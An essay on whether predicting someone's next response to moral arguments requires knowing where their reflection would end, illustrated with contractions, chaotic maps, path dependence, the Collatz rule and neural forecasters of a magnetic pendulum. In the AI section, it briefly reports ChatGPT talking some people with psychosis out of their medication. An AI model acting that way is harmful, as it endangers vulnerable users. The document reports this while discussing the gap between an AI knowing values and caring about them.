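# Does predicting how people respond to moral arguments require knowing where their reflection would end?

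## What the question is and the terms it needs

Moral reflection is the process of revising one's views about right and wrong by meeting arguments, considering cases and noticing conflicts among one's existing beliefs. For example, someone who eats meat might read an argument that the pleasure of eating it cannot justify what animals go through in factory farms. She finds the argument better than she expected and becomes a little less comfortable eating meat. The next day, a friend replies that one shopper's purchases make no difference to how many animals a farm raises, and some of her discomfort goes away.

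An observer could try to forecast her view on Tuesday evening, after the friend's reply. They could also try to forecast the view she would hold after unlimited reflection, once she had heard every argument and knew every relevant fact, supposing her views would ever settle. The question is whether a system that forecasts her next response well must also represent where her reflection would end.

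Researchers can check the short forecast within days. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 philosophy students read an argument much like Monday's and discuss it for 50 minutes in small groups. A few days later, the share of students who agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical had risen from 37% to 54%. The evidence on longer-term effects is less clear. The researchers had hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them. Of two earlier experiments they summarize, one found that students bought less meat for at least several weeks, and the other found that purchases drifted back to about their old level by the end of the academic year. Even a year is far short of unlimited reflection, and nobody has ever observed a person at the end of that, so nobody can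 directly check a forecast of what they would believe.

### Why the difference matters for AI

A common argument holds that a capable AI will learn human values even if no one teaches them to it, because it has to predict people, and what people value explains a lot of what they do. But learning what someone values is different from caring about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, make this point in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication but has talked some of them out of it. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives a reason to expect this gap between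 knowing and caring to persist. He argues that a system that knows which final goal is morally right will usually have no reason, given its existing goals, to adopt it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that knowing is not caring but thinks that early training on human concepts makes human-like motives more likely.

All of this concerns motivation and leaves open what the system has learned. "Human values" might mean the answer the meat-eater would give tomorrow or the view she would hold after thinking everything through. If predicting the next answer well requires knowing that endpoint, then a system that predicts well already has the knowledge, and the remaining problem is to get the system to act on it. If it doesn't, a system could forecast everyone's next reply almost perfectly and still contain nothing that corresponds to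 what they would want on reflection. Engineers would then have no representation of those wants in the system to use as its goal.

The same gap matters for a system's own moral views. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect on moral arguments, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Tests of how such an AI responds to one argument, or to twenty, are short-range evidence. The people handing over the decisions would presumably also want to know what the AI would value after twenty thousand arguments.

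### The terms

The meat-eater's *state* is everything about her current moral views that affects how she responds to the next argument. We can picture it as a number from 0 to 100, her confidence that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, but the number leaves out such things as whether she remembers Monday's argument, what she thinks a chicken can feel, and how much she trusts her friend. Two people who both have a confidence of 45 may therefore respond differently to the same reply, which would mean that their states were different.

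The *response rule* *F* takes a state *s* and an argument *a* and gives the next state, *F*(*s*, *a*), or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. For the meat-eater, *F* is whatever in her psychology turns 45 plus the friend's reply into 41. A *one-step predictor* is a model scored only on how well it predicts the next state, or the next few. Predicting 41 for Tuesday earns it full marks, whatever her view is next year. A *rollout* forecasts further ahead by repeatedly feeding a predictor's output back in as its input. For example, it combines the predicted 41 with Wednesday's argument to predict her next state, combines that prediction with Thursday's argument, and continues for a thousand days.

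The *endpoint* is the state, or set of states, in which reflection settles. She might become a firm vegetarian. She might hover between 60 and 70 forever, in which case that range is her endpoint. Or her view might keep changing without ever settling into a range, in which case she has no endpoint.

A *fixed point* is a state that the response rule leaves unchanged. If she stands at 80 and no further argument moves her, 80 is a fixed point. She might never reach it, though, and she might not stay there if something disturbed her. For example, she could be at exactly 50 because the considerations on either side cancel, and one stray remark would then move her away permanently. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that all nearby states move toward over time. If 80 is an attractor and a clever reply moves her down to 74, she gradually returns to 80.

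Each attractor has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that lead to it. Suppose everyone who starts above 50 ends at 80 and everyone who starts below 50 ends at 10. If an observer puts the meat-eater at 51 when she is at 49, a two-point error about her current state becomes a seventy-point error about her endpoint.

Whether such errors grow or shrink depends on the rule. A *contraction* is a rule that brings any two states closer together at every step by at least a fixed factor. Suppose two copies of the meat-eater hear the same arguments, one starting at 20 and the other at 60. If every argument halves the gap between them, the gap shrinks from 40 to 20 to 10, and soon their starting points hardly matter. Under *chaotic sensitivity*, tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially until the later states are unrelated. If the two copies started a hundredth of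 a point apart and each argument doubled that difference, they would be more than ten points apart after ten arguments.

*Path dependence* means that the outcome of reflection depends on which arguments someone met and in what order. If the meat-eater reads the case against meat first, she may hear her friend's reply as an excuse. Had she heard the reply first, she might have found the case against meat naive and ended up with a different view after the same two arguments.

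Her answers also vary with her mood and the wording of the question. *Drift* is the small average movement per step that remains once this random variation cancels out. If she goes up six points and down five on alternate days, her drift is half a point a day. A forecaster predicting only tomorrow's answer can ignore that half point with little error, but over a hundred days it adds up to fifty points.

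### What "represents the endpoint" can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that a long enough rollout of the predictor would yield the endpoint, though nobody has run one. An endpoint that follows from the predictor in this way is an *implicit endpoint*. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but someone can know the rules without knowing the answer. Any predictor whose rollout settles down has some implicit endpoint, so it takes a further argument to show that this endpoint is the meat-eater's and not an artefact of the model's mistakes.

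A stronger claim is that the predictor contains an *explicit endpoint*, one that researchers could read from its internal state without a rollout. On Monday they would find in the model, next to the forecast of 41 for Tuesday, something that stands for her eventual 80. Prediction training sometimes produces useful by-products. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* gives the example of word2vec, a program that learns to predict a word from its neighbours. Its users may care only about the list of numbers it builds for each word along the way. *The AI is the model* answers "Well, maybe" to the question of whether a system that predicts which actions will satisfy human values could also output those values as a separate object, such as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much a person values them.

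How likely a model trained to predict single steps is to learn a person's endpoint probably depends on how her views change. Suppose each argument moved the meat-eater a tenth of the way from her current position towards an endpoint of 80. A model that had learned the number 80 would predict every step better, so training on single steps would tend to teach it that number. If instead her views shift with whatever she read last, knowing her endpoint would not help a model predict her next step.

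The most demanding claim is that the predictor also identifies the endpoint as what the person would value on reflection. Forecasting where someone will end up does not automatically do this, since she might settle because she is exhausted or because everyone around her has settled. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an extreme case in which a fixed point is a terrible verdict. An answer V works like a virus, so that anyone who consults it goes on to answer V to whatever question they were considering.

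Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes a related distinction between two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one works out the sum, while the other works out what it will display, so anything it displays is correct. On Yudkowsky's account, people are like the first calculator. The meat-eater is asking whether eating meat is wrong, and "whatever I end up saying" doesn't answer that. A predictor that forecasts only what she will end up saying therefore leaves out what she was asking about. This strongest claim is the one that matters for proposals like Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which would give AI a goal based on what people would want if they knew and understood more.

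A predictor can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, so each needs its own test. The evidence comes from eight cases: mathematical rules that are known exactly, neural networks that forecast physical systems, forecasts of public opinion, language models that predict one person's change of mind, experiments on individuals, experiments on groups, simulations of reflective equilibrium, and proposals for idealizing a person's values.

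### Two opening positions

On one view, reflection consists of responding to one consideration after another, so its endpoint is just the result of applying the response rule without limit. Knowing the rule would then be enough to determine the endpoint.

*Implementing our considered judgment* works out a version of this in detail. It starts with a function, Predict, that guesses the next entry in a log of questions, each followed by the answer a particular person gave after a few days' work. While working on an answer, the person can put any other question to an oracle, *J*. If the question is whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, the meat-eater could ask *J* what chickens feel, or whether her purchases change anything, and build on the replies. *R*[*J*] denotes the answers she gives with *J*'s help. If *J* = *R*[*J*], the oracle returns what she would conclude with its help, so further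 reflection changes nothing and *J* counts as her considered judgment, or reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided that its answers may be random. If Predict is perfect, asking it what follows a question in the log gives such a *J*.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* builds on the same idea. It imagines a person consulting a machine that perfectly imitates that same person consulting such a machine, and so on, and offers this as the best precise model available of "a human's enlightened judgment". In both constructions the repetition comes from questions nested inside questions, while in the meat-eater's case it comes from arguments arriving day after day. Either way, single responses produce the entire result.

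Two further ideas make this position more plausible for predictors that have seen little of a person. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a generative rational structure, so a model can use the values it has seen a person express to infer others it has not. If he is right, a model that explains the meat-eater's answers about chickens may carry over to questions she has not been asked, though his argument is about the values she holds now and only indirectly about those she would come to hold. *Morality as Fixed Computation* goes further, accepting that moral arguments can change a person's deepest values, and even what she counts as a moral argument, but maintaining that everything develops from one starting point she already has.

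Opponents accept the result for a perfect predictor but deny that it applies to any predictor people could build. *Implementing our considered judgment* acknowledges this problem. If Predict is trained on random questions, it can answer 99.999% of them correctly and still be wrong about every question that makes sense, because nearly all random strings are garbage. The essay proposes training it instead on the kinds of questions the person would actually ask *J*. That isn't currently possible for the meat-eater, because the available data show people in their first hours of thinking about meat, while the endpoint forecast is about someone in her ten-thousandth hour.

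Reflection may also have more than one endpoint. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, makes a parallel point about the goals that an AI might acquire in training. Training corrects wrong predictions because reality "hits back", but a choice of goals has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", and the data need not favour one of them. Forecasts of reflection have the same weakness. We can check a forecast about Tuesday when Tuesday comes, but we never observe the endpoint, so we can't correct a bad forecast about it. The essay also observes that the best predictor of human answers will predict people's systematic errors. This is useful in a one-step predictor, but in a rollout the meat-eater's errors help to determine where the forecast ends up.

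The claim that the endpoint is just the rule repeated is incomplete, even if the rule *F* is known exactly. *F* takes an argument as well as a state, so repeating it requires specifying which arguments the person hears and in what order. If her views are path dependent, different sequences lead to different endpoints. A defender can answer that unlimited reflection means hearing every argument in every order. That may work, but it relies on an assumption about how she responds that a one-step predictor doesn't supply.

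Both sides can agree about a perfect predictor that has the exact starting state and a fixed list of arguments. They disagree about what happens to a small error when a rollout feeds the predictor's output back in a thousand times, which depends on the kind of rule. Under a contraction, old errors fade, so a rough predictor ends near the right endpoint. Near the boundary between two basins, a two-point error is enough to put the prediction in the wrong basin.

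## Simple rules whose next step is known exactly

A forecast of someone's eventual view may fail because the predictor was flawed or because there was no single endpoint to find. These causes are hard to tell apart when the forecast is about a person. They are much easier to tell apart with a rule that fits on one line, because anyone can calculate the next state exactly, add an error of a chosen size and track its effect. Nobody thinks moral views follow any of the rules below. But if predicting the next step accurately isn't enough to predict the endpoint even for these rules, it can't be enough for people without a further assumption about how they respond to arguments.

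### Contractions

Let *x* be the meat-eater's confidence that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, now on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each day's argument turns *x* into 0.5*x* + 0.25. Starting from 0, her confidence rises to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and approaches 0.5. Starting from 1, it falls toward 0.5. Each step halves the distance between any two states, so the rule is a contraction with factor *k* = 0.5. A contraction can't have two fixed points, since both would have to stay where they are while the rule brought them closer together. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that if the space of states has no gaps, a contraction always has a fixed point and every starting state leads to it.

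Suppose a predictor has learned 0.5*x* + 0.26 instead. Every one-step forecast is too high by 0.01. The predictor's fixed point is 0.52, so a long rollout misses the true endpoint by 0.02.

The general bound takes three lines to prove. Let *T* be the true rule, with contraction factor *k* and fixed point *p*. Let *S* be the predictor, with fixed point *q*, and suppose that its one-step forecast is never off by more than *e*. Since *T*(*p*) = *p* and *S*(*q*) = *q*,

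|*p* − *q*| = |*T*(*p*) − *S*(*q*)|

≤ |*T*(*p*) − *T*(*q*)| + |*T*(*q*) − *S*(*q*)|

≤ *k*|*p* − *q*| + *e*.

Subtracting *k*|*p* − *q*| from both sides and dividing by 1 − *k* gives |*p* − *q*| ≤ *e*/(1 − *k*). Gokavarapu, Ch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses*, prove this bound for contractions in general. They also show that when every step of a rollout adds a new error of at most *e*, the accumulated error is at most about *e*/(1 − *k*) in the long run.

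In the example, *e* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.5, so the bound is 0.02, which equals the error in the predicted endpoint. If the true rule is 0.9*x* + 0.05 and the predictor uses 0.9*x* + 0.06, the one-step error is again 0.01, but the endpoints are 0.50 and 0.60. With *k* = 0.99, the multiplier is 100, and a one-step error of 0.01 can move the endpoint by the whole width of the scale.

So the bound is weakest for people who change their minds slowly, whose next answer is also the easiest to predict. Suppose the meat-eater follows 0.99*x* + 0.005, which moves her a hundredth of the remaining way towards 0.5 with each argument. A predictor that always forecasts "no change" is never off by more than 0.005, or half a point out of 100. It would do very well in any test of one-step accuracy, but it gives no information about where her view will settle.

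The proof also shows that the predictor has to be accurate where reflection ends. It uses the error *e* only once, as |*T*(*q*) − *S*(*q*)|, the predictor's error at its own endpoint. An appendix to *Wave maps in dimension 1+1 with an external forcing* (2024) proves a similar bound for when the predictor is a contraction, in which case the distance between the endpoints is at most 1/(1 − *k*) times the predictor's error at the true endpoint. A predictor can therefore make large mistakes about people in their first hours of thinking about meat and still find the right endpoint, or make no mistakes in those hours and find the wrong one. Tests on people in those first hours are evidence about the endpoint only if the predictor is about as accurate late in reflection.

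Someone who knows *k* can also use a single step to calculate how far away the endpoint could be. Gokavarapu and colleagues give the standard result that the distance from the starting state to the endpoint is at most the length of the first step divided by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.9 and the first argument moves the meat-eater by 0.01, her endpoint is within 0.1 of where she began. If *k* is 0.5, it is within 0.02. Two people can therefore respond identically to one argument and still have quite different endpoints, because one may have much further to go after that first step.

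Even in this best case, the endpoint need not be explicit. A program could store the rule 0.5*x* + 0.25 as "halve the state and add 0.25" or as "move halfway to 0.5". Both versions give the same forecast for every state, so comparing forecasts can't distinguish them. Only the second contains the endpoint as a number someone could read off. In the first, 0.5 is the factor, and someone has to calculate the endpoint as 0.25/(1 − 0.5). So a contraction ensures that an accurate predictor has an implicit endpoint close to the true one, but not that it has an explicit one.

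### Two endpoints and the boundary between them

The rule *x* + 0.1(*x* − *x*³) has three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1. Here −1 stands for a settled view that eating meat is fine, 1 for a settled view that it is wrong, and 0 for complete indecision. The points −1 and 1 are attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins.

Suppose the meat-eater starts at 0.01. Her next state is about 0.011, and after ten steps she is only at 0.026. Then the movement speeds up, and by step 55 she is past 0.9 and approaching 1.

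Now take a predictor whose forecasts are too low by 0.002 at every step. From 0.01 it forecasts 0.009 where the true next state is 0.011. It has the direction wrong, and the rollout feeds the mistake back in, so the forecast falls further, crosses 0 on the eighth step and ends near −1. An error of 0.002 per step has become an error of 2 at the end. (The error has to recur. If the predictor were wrong once and exact afterwards, the rollout would continue from 0.009, which is still above 0, and would end at 1.)

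The same predictor does very well almost everywhere else. Near 1 the rule is a contraction with a factor of about 0.8, so the bound on the endpoint error is about 0.002/0.2, or 0.01, and a rollout from 0.5 ends at about 0.99. The predictor's only serious mistake is to put the boundary between the basins at 0.02 instead of 0. It would predict the wrong endpoint for one person in a hundred if starting views were spread evenly from −1 to 1, and for one in five if they were spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05.

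Training on single steps does little to teach a model where the boundary is. This rule's largest steps are about 0.038, while its step at 0.01 is 0.001. A model that minimizes its average error will mostly learn to get the large steps right. The sign of a tiny step near the boundary hardly affects that error, even though it determines the endpoint of everyone who starts there.

If the rule includes chance, even a perfect predictor can't tell where an undecided person will end up. Suppose each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Starting from 0.01, the meat-eater now ends near 1 with a probability of about 68% and near −1 otherwise, because noise in the first few steps determines her direction before the rule's own effect dominates. The correct forecast is then a 68% chance of vegetarianism, and predicting a single endpoint would be overconfident because her endpoint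 isn't yet settled.

### Chaos, and forecasting a climate

The logistic map, 4*x*(1 − *x*), gives a high next state when the current state is near the middle of its range and a low one when it is near either end. Someone who behaved like this would overreact, moving from 0.9 to 0.36, then to about 0.92, then back to about 0.29.

Her later states are so hard to predict because small errors in the starting state grow quickly, as a change of variable shows. If we write the state as *x* = sin²(*θ*), where *θ* is an angle, the next state is 4 sin²(*θ*) cos²(*θ*), which equals sin²(2*θ*). So each step doubles the angle, and any error in the angle doubles too. An error of one millionth reaches full size after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million. A forecast for step 100 would need the starting state to about 30 decimal places. The state after *n* steps is exactly sin²(2ⁿ*θ*), but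 this formula doesn't help anyone who has measured the start with ordinary precision.

This rule does have fixed points, at 0 and 0.75. From 0.75 the next state is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is 0.75 again. But if a state is only close to 0.75, its distance from 0.75 about doubles at each step. *Implementing our considered judgment* relies on Brouwer's theorem, which also guarantees a fixed point for the logistic map. Almost nobody following the rule would settle at that point, so a proof that a reflective equilibrium exists is no evidence that reflecting leads to it.

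How often each state occurs is still predictable. For almost every starting state, the share of time spent below a value *x* approaches (2/π) arcsin(√*x*). Someone following this rule would therefore have a confidence below 0.1 on about 20% of days, above 0.9 on another 20%, and between 0.45 and 0.55 on only about 6%.

Meteorologists draw the same distinction between weather and climate. They can't forecast whether it will rain in a town on a particular afternoon next July, because small errors in today's measurements will have grown too large by then, but they can say how many rainy days the town usually has in July. If moral reflection were chaotic, nobody could forecast what the meat-eater would believe after her ten-thousandth argument, but someone might still forecast how much of the time she would believe that eating meat is wrong. That would probably not serve the purpose for which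 people wanted the endpoint. An engineer who hoped to give an AI the goals a person would have on reflection would get a list of incompatible goals and a percentage for each.

A good one-step predictor can also get the climate, or long-run statistics, wrong. If the 4 in the rule is replaced by 3.96027, the new rule's forecast for the next step is never off by more than 0.01. But from almost any start, its rollout settles into a cycle of four values, about 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15. The true rule has no such stable cycle. An observer who trusted the rollout would wrongly conclude that the person's views eventually become regular, when the regularity comes only from the predictor's small error. Cycles this delicate tend to disappear when some random noise is added to the rule, so the risk is probably smaller for noisy systems, including people. Researchers therefore have to check a predictor's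 long-run statistics separately from its one-step errors. The same problem arises for neural networks trained on physical systems.

### The order of the arguments

All the rules so far apply the same operation at every step, so they cannot show path dependence. Suppose instead that argument A moves the meat-eater halfway from her current view to 1, and argument B moves her halfway to 0. From 0.5, A takes her to 0.75 and B then takes her to 0.375. If she hears B first, she goes to 0.25, and A then takes her to 0.625. So she ends up leaning against vegetarianism if she hears A first, and towards it if she hears B first.

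Both A and B are contractions with factor 0.5, so her starting point soon stops mattering. But they have no shared fixed point. If A and B alternate forever, she settles into a cycle of 2/3 after each A and 1/3 after each B. If they arrive at random with equal chances, in the long run she is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the last argument she heard determines which side of 0.5 she is on.

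Experiments with single arguments could miss this. For a different person, A might triple the odds she gives to the claim that eating meat is wrong, and B might divide those odds by three. From 0.5, or odds of one to one, A takes her to 0.75 and B takes her to 0.25, as before. But the order makes no difference for her, because multiplying by three and dividing by three cancel out, so both sequences bring her back to 0.5. A researcher who gave one argument each to people starting at 0.5 would record the same results under both rules. To tell the rules apart, the researcher would have to give people both arguments in both orders, or start them from different views.

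Two operations *commute* if their order doesn't matter. Requiring every pair of moral arguments to commute would be demanding, and a unique endpoint doesn't depend on it. It is enough that people who have been led apart can always be brought back together. Computer scientists call this property *confluence*. If one state can lead by different routes to two others, then some further steps lead from both to a common state. Arithmetic has this property. In (3 + 4) × (2 + 5), we can work out either bracket first, which gives different intermediate expressions, but both routes end at 49.

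Confluence is hard to check directly because it concerns routes of every length. Max Newman proved in 1942 that checking single steps is enough if every sequence of steps eventually stops. According to *Newman's lemma*, such a system is confluent if, whenever two different single steps are possible from the same state, further steps can bring the two results back together. Each starting state then has exactly one final state.

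To prove this, suppose some state can end in two different final states, and let *b* and *c* be the states reached by the first step of each route. These two states can be brought back together, and any final state reachable from where they meet is a possible ending for both. So if *b* and *c* each had only one possible final state, it would be the same one, but the two routes end differently. At least one of them must therefore have two possible final states. Repeating the argument from that state, and then from its successor, gives a sequence that never stops, which contradicts the assumption that every sequence stops.

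For moral arguments, the requirement that every sequence stops means that the meat-eater must eventually reach a point where no argument moves her any more, whichever arguments she has heard. This might be true if there were finitely many arguments and each worked only once. It would be false if old arguments could regain their force, for instance if she forgot them and heard them again. The requirement on single steps means that if one argument would make her more of a vegetarian and another would make her less of one, then after hearing either, she could always hear something further that would lead her to the same view in both cases.

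The two halving arguments fail one requirement or the other, depending on how we set them up. If they can be repeated forever, the sequence never stops. If each works only once, the sequence stops after two steps, but at 0.375 or 0.625 depending on which argument she hears first. Adding a final stage could repair this. Suppose that after hearing both arguments, she writes them down side by side, weighs them without regard to which came first, and arrives at 0.5. Both orders then lead to the same endpoint. Defenders of reflection can reasonably say that careful reflection includes something like this stage, but experiments have to establish whether people can set aside the order in which they heard the arguments.

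The lemma is false without the requirement that every sequence of steps ends. Suppose the meat-eater can lean towards vegetarianism or away from it, and can switch from either leaning to the other. When she leans towards it, she can also commit to it for good, and when she leans away, she can commit to eating meat for good. Every fork between two single steps can be closed, meaning that both routes can reach the same place. For example, if one step commits her to vegetarianism and the other switches her leaning, she can switch back after the second step and then commit to vegetarianism. The fork on the other side closes in the same way. But there are still two permanent endpoints, because she can switch any number of times and then commit from either leaning. An experimenter who tested every pair of single steps would find that all disagreements could be mended, but would be wrong to infer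 a unique endpoint.

### Drift hidden in noise

In the examples so far, the predictor was slightly wrong about something that mattered at the end. A predictor can also leave out something that hardly affects its score. Suppose the state moves by 0.01 per step on average, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on an unlimited scale such as the logarithm of the meat-eater's odds. A predictor that knows the drift has an average squared error of 0.1², or 0.0100. A predictor that always forecasts "no change" has an average squared error of 0.1² + 0.01², or 0.0101, so knowing the drift reduces the error by about 1%.

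The total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent random movements partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps the drift has moved the state by 1, and the noise typically has too. After 1,000 steps the drift has moved it by 10 and the noise typically by about 3. The predictor that looked only 1% worse is then wrong by about three times the typical random error.

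Measuring the drift takes a lot of data. The average of *n* observed steps has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*, so it takes about 400 steps for a drift of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance. Even then, the estimate is uncertain by 0.005 per step, which adds up to 5 over 1,000 steps. Reducing that 1,000-step uncertainty to 1 takes 10,000 observed steps. Researchers can't realistically observe one person responding to 10,000 arguments about meat, but they could pool many people who each respond to a few, provided that those people share the same drift. Measurements of drift in public moral opinion pool people in this way.

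A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake and show a trend that doesn't exist. If people's views are not moving on average but a trained model is too high by 0.01 at each step, its rollout will show them moving by 10 over 1,000 steps. This error worsens the model's one-step score by the same 1%. Someone who sees a steady trend in a long rollout therefore needs other evidence that it comes from people's views and not from the model's error.

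A well-measured drift gives the direction in which a state moves, but not necessarily an endpoint. With a constant drift of 0.01, the state rises forever. An endpoint requires the drift to shrink as the state approaches it and reverse on the other side. Under the contraction 0.9*x* + 0.05, for example, the state moves up on average when it is below 0.5 and down when it is above. To locate such a point by measurement, researchers need to know the drift at different states, including those that people reach only late in reflection.

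### The Collatz rule

Mathematicians may also be unable to say where a rule leads even when it has no noise and a child could apply it. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Applied repeatedly from 12, it gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and then repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. The *Collatz conjecture*, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

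Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, but computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them reach 1. Their routes are irregular. The number 26 gets there in 10 steps and 28 in 18, but 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that had passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's checker, which its developers have since fixed.

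A program that applies the Collatz rule predicts each next step perfectly, so its rollout contains no mistakes, however long it runs. If a starting number does reach 1, a long enough rollout will show it. But a number that never reached 1 might keep climbing, and the rollout would never show that it won't come down. As with chess, knowing the rule isn't enough to know the outcome, and here running the rule for longer may not be enough either.

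The drift calculation explains why most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true. Getting from one odd number in a sequence to the next means multiplying by three and then halving until the result is odd, which takes two halvings on average. So a typical step multiplies the number by about 3/4. Tao (2019), in *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, describes the logarithm of the number as a random walk with a drift of log(3/4), or about −0.29 per step, and random variation that grows as the square root of the number of steps. The random variation is about 0.98 for a single step, so the total drift exceeds it after about a dozen steps and is nearly three times as large after 100.

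This describes typical numbers, though, and the sequences aren't really random. The statistical picture is reliable only for a limited number of steps, which depends on the logarithm of the starting number. After that, nothing guarantees that the halvings still occur as they would by chance.

Tao proved that the sequence from almost every starting number *N* eventually falls below *f*(*N*), where *f* can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, such as log log log log *N*. "Almost every" means that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of all numbers when each number *N* is weighted by 1/*N*. There may still be infinitely many exceptions, and falling below a slowly growing bound is weaker than reaching 1.

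Tao describes an obstacle that applies to rollouts in general. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that almost every starting number eventually leads to a smaller one. Applying this result repeatedly doesn't prove that almost every start keeps descending, because the exceptions are rare among all numbers, but the first descent could take nearly every start to one of them. Tao's proof depends on finding probability distributions that the rule changes little enough for the descents to be chained.

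A predictor of moral views faces the same obstacle, because its own rollout may put people in states that are rare today and in which its predictions are wrong.

The endings one finds for the Collatz rule also depend on which numbers one tests. It has other endings when applied to negative whole numbers. Starting from −5, the sequence goes to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5, and another cycle passes through −17. Someone who had tested 10²¹ positive numbers would have seen the same ending every time, and would have had no reason from those tests to expect several endings among the negative numbers.

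Mathematicians may well find a method that settles the Collatz rule itself. But the rule belongs to a wider family of rules that multiply and add differently depending on the remainder when the number is divided by some fixed value, and John Conway proved in 1972 that no general method can determine whether a given start reaches 1 for every rule in that family. These rules can imitate any computer program, so such a method would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. *Generalized Collatz Maps with Almost Bounded Orbits* (2021) concludes that there is "no hope" of a computable condition that picks out exactly the rules whose sequences all stay bounded, and it studies a special family of rules that its methods can handle. Human reflection may be much better behaved than the worst of these rules, but knowing the response rule exactly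 would not be enough to show that.

### When one-step accuracy is enough

The endpoint follows most directly from accurate one-step predictions when the rule is a contraction with a factor well below 1 and the predictor stays accurate throughout. If the rule has several attractors, the same reasoning applies within each basin of attraction, as long as the person doesn't start close to a boundary. If the arguments vary, either their order must not matter or the predictor must know it in advance.

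Some of this can be tested within days or weeks. To estimate the contraction factor, researchers could give people with opposing views the same arguments and measure how much of the gap between them remains. If a gap of 40 points falls to 36, the factor for that argument is about 0.9, and a one-step error of one point could grow to ten points by the end. To look for path dependence, they could give groups the same arguments in different orders, then continue the discussion to see whether the groups' views converge. These experiments are still short-range, but they measure how starting views and the order of arguments affect people's responses, which a score for predicting the next answer doesn't capture.

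Some other conditions cannot be tested in short experiments. The claim that reflection eventually stops covers all possible sequences of arguments, so testing finitely many cannot prove it, just as checking the first 10²¹ numbers does not prove that the Collatz rule always reaches 1. No one can measure the contraction factor late in reflection either, so a forecaster has to assume that people will still respond to arguments roughly as they do now. That assumption is modest for small changes of view over a few weeks, but a forecast of unlimited reflection depends mostly on it, and improving the one-step predictor does nothing to support it.

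## Neural networks trained to predict physical systems

The examples with simple rules used predictor errors whose size and location were chosen by hand. A neural network's errors arise from training, so only experiments can show whether they change the endpoint. Physical systems suit such experiments because researchers can use the true equations to calculate where a system ends up and compare that with where the network's rollout ends up. They can also search the network's internal activity for information about the endpoint.

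### A pendulum over three magnets

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, simulated an iron bob hanging above three identical magnets at the corners of a triangle. Friction slows the bob, so from almost every starting point it comes to rest pointing at one of the magnets. These three resting positions are the attractors, and the starting points that lead to each one form its basin. The bob may first swing erratically between magnets, and in places the basins are so finely interleaved that a slight shift in the starting point changes where the bob ends up. The forecasting models received the bob's full state, two numbers for position and two for velocity, without noise.

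The forecasters were *reservoir computers*. In the standard kind, observations drive a random network with fixed connections, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the network's activity into a forecast of the next state. The network has a memory, so each forecast has to begin with a warm-up, a stretch of real observations from the trajectory being forecast. Zhang and Cornelius made the test easy by training each network on one trajectory and testing it on the same one. In their main example, the forecasts were useless until the warm-up covered about six units of time, and then the error dropped sharply. By then the bob had lost almost enough energy to be trapped at one magnet. Other starting points gave the same pattern. This is like being able to predict that the meat-eater would become a vegetarian only after watching her until hardly any argument could change the outcome.

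A newer design, called next-generation reservoir computing, needs almost no warm-up. It predicts the change in the state as a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities the designer chooses to calculate from the current state and a few recent ones. Zhang and Cornelius compared three sets of features. With polynomials, which use no knowledge of magnets, the forecaster fitted the training data very well, but most of its rollouts diverged to infinity. The next set had up to 1,000 functions shaped much like the pull of a magnet but centred at random places. With all 1,000, the typical error on the training data was 0.0005, in a region three units wide. Yet rollouts from 46.6% of starting points ended at the wrong magnet. Random guessing would be wrong 66.7% of the time, and most of the forecaster's successes came from starting points near a magnet, where the outcome is least uncertain.

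The third set contained the exact force terms from the true equations, and the forecaster using it predicted the right magnet 98.6% of the time. Even after training on a single trajectory, which ended at one magnet, it was right 85% of the time across all three basins. But the magnets are one unit apart, and accuracy fell below 50% when Zhang and Cornelius shifted the magnets' assumed coordinates by random amounts of up to 0.01.

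With each set of features, forecasters sometimes predicted the wrong magnet even from starting points in their training data, though they had fit those trajectories almost perfectly. During training, the forecaster predicts each state from the true states before it, so its errors can't build up. In a rollout, it predicts from its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate and may put the predicted bob on the wrong side of a basin boundary, as in the two-endpoint rule.

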